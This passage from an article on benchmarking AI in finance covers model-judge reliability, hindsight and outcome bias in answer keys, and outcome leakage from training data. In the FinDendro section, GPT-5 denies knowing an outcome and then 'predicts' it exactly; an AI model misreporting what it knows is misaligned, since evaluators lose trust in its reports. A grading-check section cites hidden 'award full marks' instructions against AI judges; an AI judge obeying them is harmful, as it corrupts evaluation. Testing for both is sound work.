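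Akyürek and colleagues asked other experts whether the criteria themselves were accurate and relevant, and the experts approved 93.9% of them. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it isn't comparable with the kappas. It also doesn't measure agreement on grades, since experts can accept a criterion and still disagree on whether an answer meets it. The model scores are dated. The best of 20 models from 2025 earned 51% on the finance tasks and 39% on the harder half.

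### ValueBlindBench and the grading of investment rationales

An investment rationale, the written reason for a trade, is harder to grade than a PRBench answer because it rests on a view of the future. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) asked when a model judge's marks on such rationales are reliable enough to publish.

Chang and colleagues had four models manage a simulated portfolio of cryptocurrencies. Each time, a model received 60 one-minute price records with the dates removed, its current holdings and limits such as a cap on borrowing. It then chose trades and explained them. This produced 1,000 rationales, and the researchers added 100 controls, half of them long, confident and wrong, and half correct but at most 60 tokens long.

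Judges from three model families (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) marked all 1,100 rationales from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Before seeing any marks, Chang and colleagues set rules for publication based on the judges' agreement, measured by weighted kappa and averaged over the three pairs of judges. They could publish a result if kappa was at least 0.4. If it was between 0.2 and 0.4, they could report only that the grading had a problem, and if it was below 0.2, they had to stop.

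| Criterion | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Coherence of the action | 0.94 |
| Fit with the risk | 0.88 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.79 |
| Size of the position | 0.76 |
| Use of information | 0.60 |
| Awareness of constraints | 0.20 |
| Overall score | 0.72 |

The judges barely agreed on one criterion, though the overall figure doesn't show it. The criterion matters because a fund would want to know whether a system respects its limits on cash and borrowing. Chang and colleagues suspected vague wording, so they rewrote the descriptions of each mark so that a 5 required explicit arithmetic against the limits, and had GPT-5.5 mark 120 of the rationales again. The average on this criterion fell by 0.42 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place on it. Because only one judge marked the rationales again, this doesn't show that the new wording improves agreement.

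It is unclear from the paper whether the 0.72 includes the 100 controls, which all the judges marked very low on average. Suppose two judges give every control a 2 and give each of the other 1,000 rationales a 4 or a 5 at random. Their weighted kappa is about 0.69, even though they agree only that the controls are bad. A grader should therefore exclude controls when calculating agreement.

All three judges ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first overall, and it stayed first when Chang and colleagues removed the Claude judge from the panel. The other three models were within 0.03 points of one another, and their order depended on the judge, so a benchmark with a single judge would have reported only one of these orders.

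### The short rationales

The judges gave the long, wrong controls an average score of 1.44, so length and confidence alone did not produce high scores. But they gave the short, correct controls an average of only 1.54, compared with 4.35 for ordinary rationales. Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges severely penalize rationales shorter than about 60 tokens, whatever their content.

Their other results make that explanation doubtful. Most of Gemini's ordinary rationales (84%) were also below 60 tokens, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' averages differed by less than 0.01 points. Gemini's average must have been above 4 for the overall average to reach 4.35. If every rationale below 60 tokens lost nearly three points, Gemini's average would have been far below GPT-5.5's.

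A more likely cause is that the short controls left out content the criteria reward. They were specified to contain no hedging, but one of the six criteria rewards the handling of uncertainty. A correct trade with a two-line reason can also easily omit the position's size and the portfolio's limits. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a dislike of brevity from a demand that every criterion be covered. Either way, a system could gain marks by writing a fuller memo without making a better decision.

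The experiment also differs greatly from due diligence. An hour of cryptocurrency prices contains no accounts, contracts or management forecasts, and Chang and colleagues say their results may not carry over to company research. Their method of testing the judges carries over more easily than their numerical results.

### Experts as instruments to be tested

Chang and colleagues did not compare their model judges with people, and they argue that this would not have settled which marks were right. An investment committee doesn't know the outcome either, and its members may disagree, prefer polished memos or share their institution's habits. Chang and colleagues call a human panel another measurement instrument, which should pass the same agreement tests and controls as a model judge. They offer no data on experts to support this argument.

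In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers graded answers to 30 legal tasks from Harvey. None is a finance task, although one involves identifying the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. Each lawyer alternated between two grading methods, scoring three answers against an expert rubric for one task and choosing the better answer in each of three pairs for the next.

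| | Rubric scores | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlation for pairs is high because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels, and pooling many modestly accurate choices produces an accurate ranking. Pooling did little for the rubric scores. On about three quarters of the criteria, the better and worse answers received the same points.

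The "better" answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated 300 comparisons after generating a new version of the lower-quality answer that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped and hurt equally, a comparison without any length difference would give:

(70.3 + 43.7) ÷ 2 = 57.0%

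About two thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss was therefore linked to length. The longer version may have contained more useful analysis, so this isn't necessarily bias, but it supports the claim that experts need testing too. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the intended answer only 55.7% of the time. They may have judged worse or valued something other than what the prompts varied.

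*SoK* (2026), a review that covers the grading of legal answers, also objects that the prompts improved every aspect of an answer together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. Rubrics are designed to detect those differences. For example, two Calder memos might be equally well written, but a rubric would show that only one mentions the cancellation clause.

All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order better when comparing answers in pairs than when scoring them with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it in 89.0% of comparisons using pairs, against 46.5% using the rubric. For GPT-5.4, deductions explain much of the rubric's failure. The better answers earned slightly more positive points, but larger deductions for supposed faults cancelled the gain.

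For a finance test, comparing pairs of memos is a good way to rank systems if the grader controls for length. It can't show whether either memo is good enough to send to an investment committee, or what is missing. A rubric can show both, so the best design may be to have graders compare two memos using the rubric. According to *SoK*, a model judge that did this on US law exams matched ordinary rubric grading.

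### Giving the judge a correct answer

A model judge may also be unable to answer the question it is grading. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions that professionals wrote and answered. The same professionals marked answers from six models as correct or incorrect. The researchers added a smaller set of math and reasoning questions, then compared the experts' marks with those of model judges. The table gives the kappa between GPT-4o and the experts.

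| What GPT-4o had to compare with | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| A correct answer written by a person | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it could not answer itself. Giving it its own answer as a reference didn't help, but with a person's answer it graded them well. The accuracy of the reference answer matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the model judges' agreement averaged 0.46 with no reference answer, 0.61 with a model's answer that people had verified, and 0.69 with a person's answer. Agreement fell to 0.21 when the reference answer contained a deliberate error, so a wrong reference answer can be worse than none.

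Claude Opus 4.6, a newer judge than GPT-4o, shows the same weakness. In *When the Judge is Wrong*, Sudjianto and Lau had it grade answers to 454 questions about financial documents. It accepted 40.4% of the wrong answers when it saw only the question and the answer, and 31.7% when it also had the source document. When given the correct answer and strict instructions, it accepted 7.1%. Sudjianto and Lau promote their own checking method as the alternative. Their questions also have definite answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model grades judgment. More recent judges probably make fewer such mistakes, but anyone grading with one would have to measure that.

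On a disputed question, the judge needs the range of answers seen in practice or a list of accepted conventions, rather than a single reference answer. The judge also needs the facts that a good answer can't get wrong.

### When two marks are both defensible

Sometimes the mark itself is open to dispute. Suppose a criterion is that the memo "treats the cancellation clause as a material risk", and the memo describes the clause in detail but concludes that the utility will probably stay. A careful expert could defend either a yes or a no, but most grading forms allow only one.

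Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that a benchmark can rank the wrong judge highest when raters must pick one of two defensible marks. People and models differ in which mark they tend to pick, so a judge can score well by sharing the experts' tendency, even if it makes more real mistakes.

Suppose experts mark 100 memos yes or no, and only one mark is defensible for 60 of them, while either is defensible for the other 40. The experts always mark those 40 no when they have to choose.

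| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear memos | 48 | 57 |
| Same mark as the experts on the 40 disputed memos | 40 | 10 |
| Apparent agreement with the experts | 88% | 67% |
| Marks that no expert would defend | 12 | 3 |

A benchmark that looks only at agreement would choose judge A, which makes four times as many indefensible marks.

Guerdan and colleagues propose that graders record every mark they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. A simpler version adds a "maybe" option, which graders are told to use whenever both yes and no are reasonable. They prove that when graders must choose a single mark, no calculation can recover the response sets unless the form covers cases where more than one mark is reasonable. In their experiments on 11 rating tasks, the judge that looked best under these forced marks performed up to 31% worse than the one their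 method selected. The tasks involved matters such as toxicity and factual accuracy, and the judges were commercial models of the time, so the size of the effect in finance is unknown.

Their method also leaves the user to decide what a "maybe" should mean. A buyer screening a data room might want every possible material risk flagged, while a partner reading the final memo would want only the serious ones. Graders might also use "maybe" to avoid hard decisions. Requiring them to defend each "maybe" in a sentence would discourage this and give the benchmark's author a list of criteria to rewrite.

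### Checks a grader can run

The cheapest way to check a model judge is to have a second judge mark the same work. The second judge should come from another developer, if possible one whose models are not in the test. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often, on average, when they had written those answers themselves. GAUGE's second judge gave lower marks but ranked the same agent first, which supports the first-place result more than the exact scores. Two judges can still make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that their marks are right.

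Padded and terse controls test whether a judge rewards length. The evaluator takes a memo that experts have already marked, pads one copy with paragraphs that add nothing new, and cuts another to the fewest words that still meet every criterion. All three versions should get about the same mark. Someone has to check that the short version meets every criterion, or the result will be as hard to interpret as ValueBlindBench's. A fourth version could contain a hidden instruction to award full marks, because *SoK* reports that such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders.

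The grader should then calculate agreement separately for each criterion, using ordinary work and excluding the controls. A low kappa can mean that the wording is vague or that nearly every memo received the same mark, so the grader also needs the table of marks. Experts should go through the same checks, and at least two of them should mark some of the same memos independently.

Human review is most useful where graders disagree. In Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a study of fact-checking for research reports, specialists working alone were right about only 60.8% of test claims. They then reviewed disputes instead, comparing the existing answer and its reasons with a model's evidence against it, and accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds. Those claims had known answers, so review may help less with a disputed valuation, but an expert can at least see the strongest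 case for each mark.

An expert should review the marks on which judges disagree and a sample of those on which they agree. Suppose two judges mark 50 memos on 20 criteria each, which makes 1,000 marks, and disagree on 120. The expert reviews those 120 and a random 50 of the other 880. If the expert rejects five of the 50, about 88 of the 880 agreed marks are probably wrong, and a review of the disputes alone would have missed them all.

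## Keeping knowledge of the outcome out of the answer key

Many finance tests use past cases, so the expert who writes the answer key often knows how the company fared. Suppose a bank lent to a retailer in April 2021 and the retailer collapsed in 2023. An expert preparing the case in 2026 sees in the 2021 annual report that unsold stock was growing faster than sales. Because of the collapse, the expert makes this a required point and treats a recommendation to lend as an error. But the same report described a new warehouse that the retailer was filling before opening more shops. A model whose memo mentions the stock growth, attributes it to the warehouse and recommends the loan would fail, although a careful credit officer could have written the same memo in 2021.

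### How an outcome changes what looks important

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the founding experiment on hindsight bias, from 1975. Students in Israel read short descriptions of little-known events, such as a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each event had four possible endings. Some students learned nothing about the ending, while others read that a particular one had happened, which was usually false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

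Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across six versions of the experiment, students who were told an ending rated it more likely than students who weren't in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The average gap was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before.

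The students also rated how relevant each fact was to the ending, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats averaged 4.28 among students who didn't know the ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British won, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkas won. Here too, students told to ignore the ending could not do so. An expert makes much the same judgment when deciding which facts a memo must mention and how many marks each one earns.

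Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The team that succeeded also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports more than 800 papers on the subject and describes the bias in fields that include medical diagnosis, auditing and business startups. This evidence makes it reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in an answer key, but not to assume that every expert shifts by ten points.

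Hindsight can also affect when people think they could have known something. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome while events unfolded, then tried to reconstruct their estimates. The participants remembered the pattern of their estimates well but placed it too early. An expert who made the same mistake about the retailer might correctly identify every sign of trouble but place some before the as-of date when they belong after it. The events in the experiment lasted less than a minute, so the result is only suggestive for memories that span years.

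### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias can distort a grade even when the grader knows the exact odds and hindsight therefore can't inflate them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 40 people rated the thinking behind simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man could take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the man had no other information.

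| His choice | Result | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

The result of the wheel spin changed the rating of the same gamble by 14 points. The rating of the safe choice also depended on what the man had missed by making it. A fund's decision to turn down a company could likewise be rated lower if the company later does well.

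Baron and Hershey found the effect in medical decisions too. Twenty students rated a physician's decision to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. Their ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not count, but still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

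That sample was tiny, but the finding has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. An expert's sincere promise to ignore the outcome is therefore little protection against this bias.

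Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision if the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. This rarely applies to a benchmark, because the grader can read the same files as the model and see its reasoning.

### Auditors judged after a failure

Auditors face this problem when a company whose accounts they approved collapses. *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality* (Duh and Lin, 2010) found that Taiwanese judges rated an audit significantly lower if they knew the outcome, although more experienced judges were less affected. Auditors who know that a company failed also tend to rate the adverse facts as more relevant than the mitigating ones.

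People can also give an outcome too little weight. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of negligence with the probability from Bayes' rule. According to *Judging Auditor Negligence*, people were too harsh when that probability was below 40% and could be too lenient when it was higher. Telling every evaluator to be more forgiving would therefore correct excessive harshness but worsen excessive leniency.

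According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. In auditing, a warning alone has been only weakly effective against outcome bias. Instructions that explain why the outcome is irrelevant, or stress how serious the evaluation is, have worked better.

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to "consider the opposite" by explaining how events could have turned out differently. In one study that Roese and Vohs review, physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though some remained. The method works best with two or three alternatives. People who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was plausible.

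Expertise doesn't reliably reduce hindsight bias either. An early meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but a later one with more studies found no relation. Roese and Vohs suggest that experts improve when they get frequent, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do and stockbrokers don't. Deal professionals are probably like stockbrokers, since they may wait years to learn whether a purchase was wise.

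### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose stock grows faster than sales at 60% of retailers that later fail and at 20% of those that survive, and that 5% of all retailers fail. Of 1,000 retailers:

| | Fail | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows faster than sales | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| It does not | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a retailer with the warning sign will fail:

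(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.03 ÷ 0.22 = 13.6%

The sign is useful because it raises the estimated chance of failure from 5% to about 14%, but 190 of the 220 retailers that show it survive. An expert who studies only failures sees the sign in three out of five cases and sees none of the 190 survivors that also show it.

A 14% risk also doesn't settle whether to lend. Suppose the bank earns $10 on every $100 it lends if the retailer survives, and loses $40 if it fails. The expected result is:

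0.864 × $10 − 0.136 × $40 = a gain of about $3.20

If the bank would lose $80 instead, the expected result is a loss of about $2.30. The expected result is zero if the bank would lose about $63. Two competent lenders who disagree about how much the bank could recover from a bankrupt retailer can therefore reach opposite decisions. Approving the loan was also defensible, even though the retailer failed. A fair key would require the memo to mention the stock, estimate the risk and show how the loan's terms cover it.

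An expert who searches a failed company's file for warning signs will nearly always find some. If each of ten possible signs appears independently in 20% of surviving companies, 89% of those companies will show at least one.

### How courts judge past decisions

Roese and Vohs note that the law in many countries allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time. They also cite many experiments in which people who judged a defendant's past conduct failed to do this.

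US courts call this problem "fraud by hindsight" in lawsuits that accuse companies of misleading investors. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a shareholder of the bank Chase Manhattan argued that bad news in its later annual reports should have appeared in earlier ones. The appeals court used the phrase to describe this argument and upheld the dismissal of the case. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), investors sued the auditor of another bank, Continental Illinois, after its loans went bad. They lost because a gap between earlier optimism and later losses does not show that anyone lied. An investor has to point to something the company or its auditor knew when it made the statement.

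The business judgment rule protects directors in a similar way. Courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. In 2009, a Delaware court applied the rule to Citigroup's directors. Shareholders had listed public warning signs about the mortgage market and argued that the directors should have acted on them. The court dismissed those claims, which it saw as an attempt to hold directors liable for business decisions that had turned out badly.

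Scholars disagree about whether such rules work. The law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in 1998 that they are a sensible second best, because judges and jurors can't put an outcome out of their minds and the rules spare them from deciding whether a choice was reasonable. But in 2004, after studying court opinions on "fraud by hindsight", Rachlinski and two colleagues, Mitu Gulati and Donald Langevoort, concluded that judges mostly used the phrase to dismiss weak-looking cases early and did little to correct for hindsight bias. Protective rules also shield some careless decisions along with the reasonable ones. And hindsight can affect judgments about whether directors informed themselves, because after a collapse, a report that nobody requested looks obviously necessary.

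A benchmark author can borrow the courts' demand for evidence from the time of the decision, but can't refuse to grade decisions, since that is the purpose of the test. Unlike a court, the author can recruit experts who don't know the outcome. A lawsuit usually begins because something went wrong, so everyone involved already knows how the decision turned out.

### Hindsight in the case file

Even a perfect answer key can't fix a case description written after the outcome. The best measurement of this problem comes from medicine, where researchers often build benchmark cases from hospital discharge summaries. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had four language models diagnose 1,053 emergency patients from different versions of their records.

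| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Facts recorded on arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| A benchmark-style summary written afterwards | 39.7% |
| The patient history in the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The summaries had already passed a filter that rejected any that revealed the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues then deleted diagnosis terms from every version. Accuracy fell for every version, but the gap between them stayed the same. Some of the remaining clues were symptoms that a writer who knew the diagnosis may have chosen to include.

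The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the hospital's data contained no notes from the doctor's first conversation with the patient, and some of the extra details may have been available on arrival. The ranking of six AI agents barely changed between versions, which suggests that this kind of hindsight inflates scores more than it reorders systems.

A summary of the retailer's finances could have the same fault if it mentioned the growing stock but left out the new warehouse. Removing the retailer's name would not restore the missing fact. A finance benchmark should give the model original documents from before the as-of date instead of a later summary. If the benchmark has to use a summary, its developers could also test models on the original documents and report both scores.

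### Do model judges have these biases?

The evidence on language models is thin and mixed. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models estimated how likely each result was, first without knowing what had happened and then after learning it, with an instruction to set the result aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all rated the known result slightly less likely after learning it, the opposite of the shift seen in people. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points, so the wording of the instruction may matter, and a model may overcorrect. Jhang notes that Matsuura and colleagues, by contrast, found shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared patients' timelines.

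Neither experiment covers the grading of decisions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) lists a related bias, "fallacy oversight", in which a model judge ignores errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct. Such a judge might not mark down a careless memo whose recommendation happened to turn out well.

No published experiment seems to have tested model judges for outcome bias in finance, but a benchmark author could run one cheaply. The judge would mark the same memo three times, in separate sessions: once with no outcome, once with a statement that the company prospered, and once with a statement that it failed. Any consistent difference in the marks would be bias, because the memo is the same. The company would be invented, so that the judge's training data couldn't reveal a real outcome.

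### Writing the key

The author should first set the as-of date and collect only documents the analyst could have had by then. For a current deal, the author can store a dated, unalterable copy of the answer key before the outcome is known. For a past deal, the author has to find experts who don't know what happened to write the key, give them the documents without the company's name, and ask them afterwards whether they recognized it. If they did, someone else should write that key.

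Each point in the key needs a source and the date on which an analyst could have seen it. For the retailer, with an as-of date of April 1, 2021, part of that record might look like this:

| Draft point | Earliest evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stock grew faster than sales | Annual report, March 2021 | Require it |
| The new warehouse may explain the growth | Annual report, March 2021 | Accept this view or a reasoned rejection of it |
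| A supplier had privately demanded faster payment | Letter of January 2021, public since 2023 | Remove it unless the letter is in the model's files |
| The bank should refuse the loan | The collapse in 2023 | Replace it with a requirement to justify the decision |

The supplier's letter is the easiest of these to get wrong, because it existed on the as-of date but the bank could not have seen it.

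A second expert can then read the key for signs of hindsight, such as "clearly" or "should have seen", but these can be hard to pinpoint. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained readers agreed fairly well on whether a news article contained hindsight (a kappa of 0.63), but poorly on which words showed it. The six language models in that study were much worse than people at locating biased passages in general, so an author should not leave this check to a model.

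The test also needs companies that showed the same signs and survived. Otherwise, a model that rejects every loan will get a perfect score. But in a set with equal numbers of failed and surviving retailers, a retailer with growing stock would be 75% likely to fail, instead of the 14% in the example above. The test's author can keep the natural proportions or, if that requires too many cases, tell the model the real failure rate and judge its estimates against that rate.

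If only informed experts are available, they should explain how the company might have survived before they assign any marks. The author can also measure the remaining bias by having a few uninformed experts assign marks to the same draft points. If informed experts give a point ten marks and uninformed experts give it three, the point probably got much of its weight from knowledge of the outcome.

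### Three published benchmarks

Hedge-Bench satisfies the most important rule, because the analysts on its recorded calls spoke before they could know what would happen to the company. Its weak point is the language model that later turned each call into a rubric. If the model had information about what happened after the call, the rubric might favor the remarks that proved right. The main check Cho and colleagues describe was whether the documents support each point, and a point chosen with hindsight could pass that check.

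Some of the experts who reviewed DeepFinance's solutions may have known how the original deals ended. That knowledge would matter little in the Corliss task, where most of the answer can be found in the documents, but it would matter more in a task that involves judging which risks deserve attention.

GAUGE's answer key is less open to hindsight because its general criteria don't require a memo to name the risk that later materialized. Hindsight could still affect the marking, because the workbooks concern well-known companies such as Verizon. A human judge may remember how the shares performed afterwards, and a model judge's training data may include that information. Agreement between the judge and the experts can't rule this out, since the same history may have influenced them all.

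## Testing whether the model already knows the outcome

Experts who never heard of the retailer's collapse can write a fair answer key for the 2021 loan, but they can't prevent outcome leakage. An evaluator can check for it with a series of tests, starting with a single question that takes little effort to ask.

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, which come to hold a compressed record of which words and events go together. A collection from 2025 contains both the retailer's 2021 annual report and the news of its bankruptcy, and training associates the two regardless of which came first. When the model is tested on the 2021 report, that association can lead it to treat the growing inventory as a warning sign, even if its written reasoning never mentions a bankruptcy.

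In July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". If the same model reads the loan headline in a backtest and calls it good news, nobody can tell whether it analyzed the headline or remembered the price rise.

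Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) suggest in *The Memorization Problem* that a task is at risk if an analyst's answer would change once the analyst knew what happened next. Copying revenue from a filing is usually safe, but listing the important risks in a 2007 earnings call is not, because a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis can pick out the worries that came true. By this standard, most of a diligence memo is at risk.

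### Asking for the outcome

The easiest test is to ask the model about the outcome without supplying any documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, whose stated knowledge cutoff is October 2023. The pre-cutoff share price figures start in 2014, and the other two series start in 1990.

| What GPT-4o had to recall | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
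| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Month-end share price, largest fifth of companies | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Month-end share price, smallest fifth | 15.2% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o recalled share prices much better for large companies than for small ones. For dates before the model's cutoff, the prices it recalled moved in the right direction 80% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 49% for the smallest. Testing on small companies should therefore leak fewer outcomes, although a model that can't recall a small company's share price may still recall that the company went bankrupt.

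The evaluator should also ask the same questions about months after the model's training cutoff. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues added the two previous months' prices to the question, GPT-4o got the direction right about 74% of the time for months before the cutoff and between 72% and 76% of the time for months after it. Without the later months, the 74% would have looked like memory. Hardly anyone can predict share prices that well, so these figures probably reflect how the study scored direction.

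A correct answer to a question this specific is good evidence that the model knows the outcome, but a wrong answer or a refusal is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the model might recall the outcome if the question were worded differently. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat any measured recall as a lower bound.

### What models know and what they claim to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can report which outcomes it knows. It used FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. These include 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, before any revision. The benchmark tests each fact with four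 separate prompts, shown here for one inflation figure.

| Prompt | Question | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What was inflation in June 2023? | Four values |
| Recall | Recall the value from memory | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict inflation in June 2023 | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | Assume that today is May 31, 2023, and predict it | The same as for "predict" |

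The four values are about one typical monthly change apart, so a model can often find the right one by repeating the previous month's figure. This works for 47% of the numerical facts, and Qian and colleagues leave those out when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve's rate stayed unchanged in 78% of months, so they average the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged months. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which pure guessing would score:

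(1,007 × 25% + 333 × 33.3%) ÷ 1,340 = 27%

| Model | Correct on the controlled facts | Claimed to know | Correct on facts it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only about 45% of them, a gap of about 31 points. The 45% is implied by other figures in the paper. The paper's 38% figure is the share of all 2,226 facts that GPT-5 claimed to know, so comparing it with the 76% would overstate the gap. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the right value 59% of the time and claimed to know it 5% of the time.

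GPT-5 isn't necessarily concealing what it knows. When it claimed to know a value, it was right 95% of the time, so it seems to make that claim only when it is nearly certain. A person who could pick the right price from four options three times out of five might also honestly say "I don't know". But such partial memory is enough to bias a backtest. If an evaluator keeps only the facts that GPT-5 claims not to know, GPT-5 still gets 75% of them right within the period its knowledge covers, compared with 33% for later facts.

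The weaker models made different errors. Llama overstated its knowledge, and two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored only 36% and 37%.

### Telling the model to forget

Many backtests instruct the model to answer as if it were a past date. FinDendro's fourth prompt measures what that does.

| Model | Claimed prior knowledge, without and with the date | Accuracy, without and with the date |
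|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

Telling the models an earlier date nearly eliminated claims of knowledge in three of the four, without changing their accuracy. When GPT-5 was told that it was December 31, 2020, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "predicted" $55.51, which was exactly right. When given a date, GPT-5 presented 99% of its answers about the period before its knowledge cutoff as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy for the period after the cutoff was 39%, so an evaluator who saw only the 82% would overestimate its ability to forecast.

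Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked it about US economic growth from 2011 to 2023. The results depended on where they put the instruction. When it was only in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time about whether growth was above 2.5%. When they also put it in the user's message, GPT-4o refused to answer 38 of 51 questions and got 69% of the rest right.

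The lower score doesn't show that GPT-4o forgot anything. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no such result can, because a correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may come from ignorance or from imitating someone who doesn't know. They prove that, without further assumptions, the answers a model gives under such instructions carry no information about what it would have forecast if it had never seen the outcome. This is a worst case, and comparisons between periods or models can still provide some information.

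*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, some settled before every model's cutoff and the others after it. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and graded them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two sets.

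Older questions might be easier, so the researchers checked the early forecasts of Metaculus users. Those forecasts scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. The models' remaining gap was about 0.07, so difficulty explains only a small part of it.

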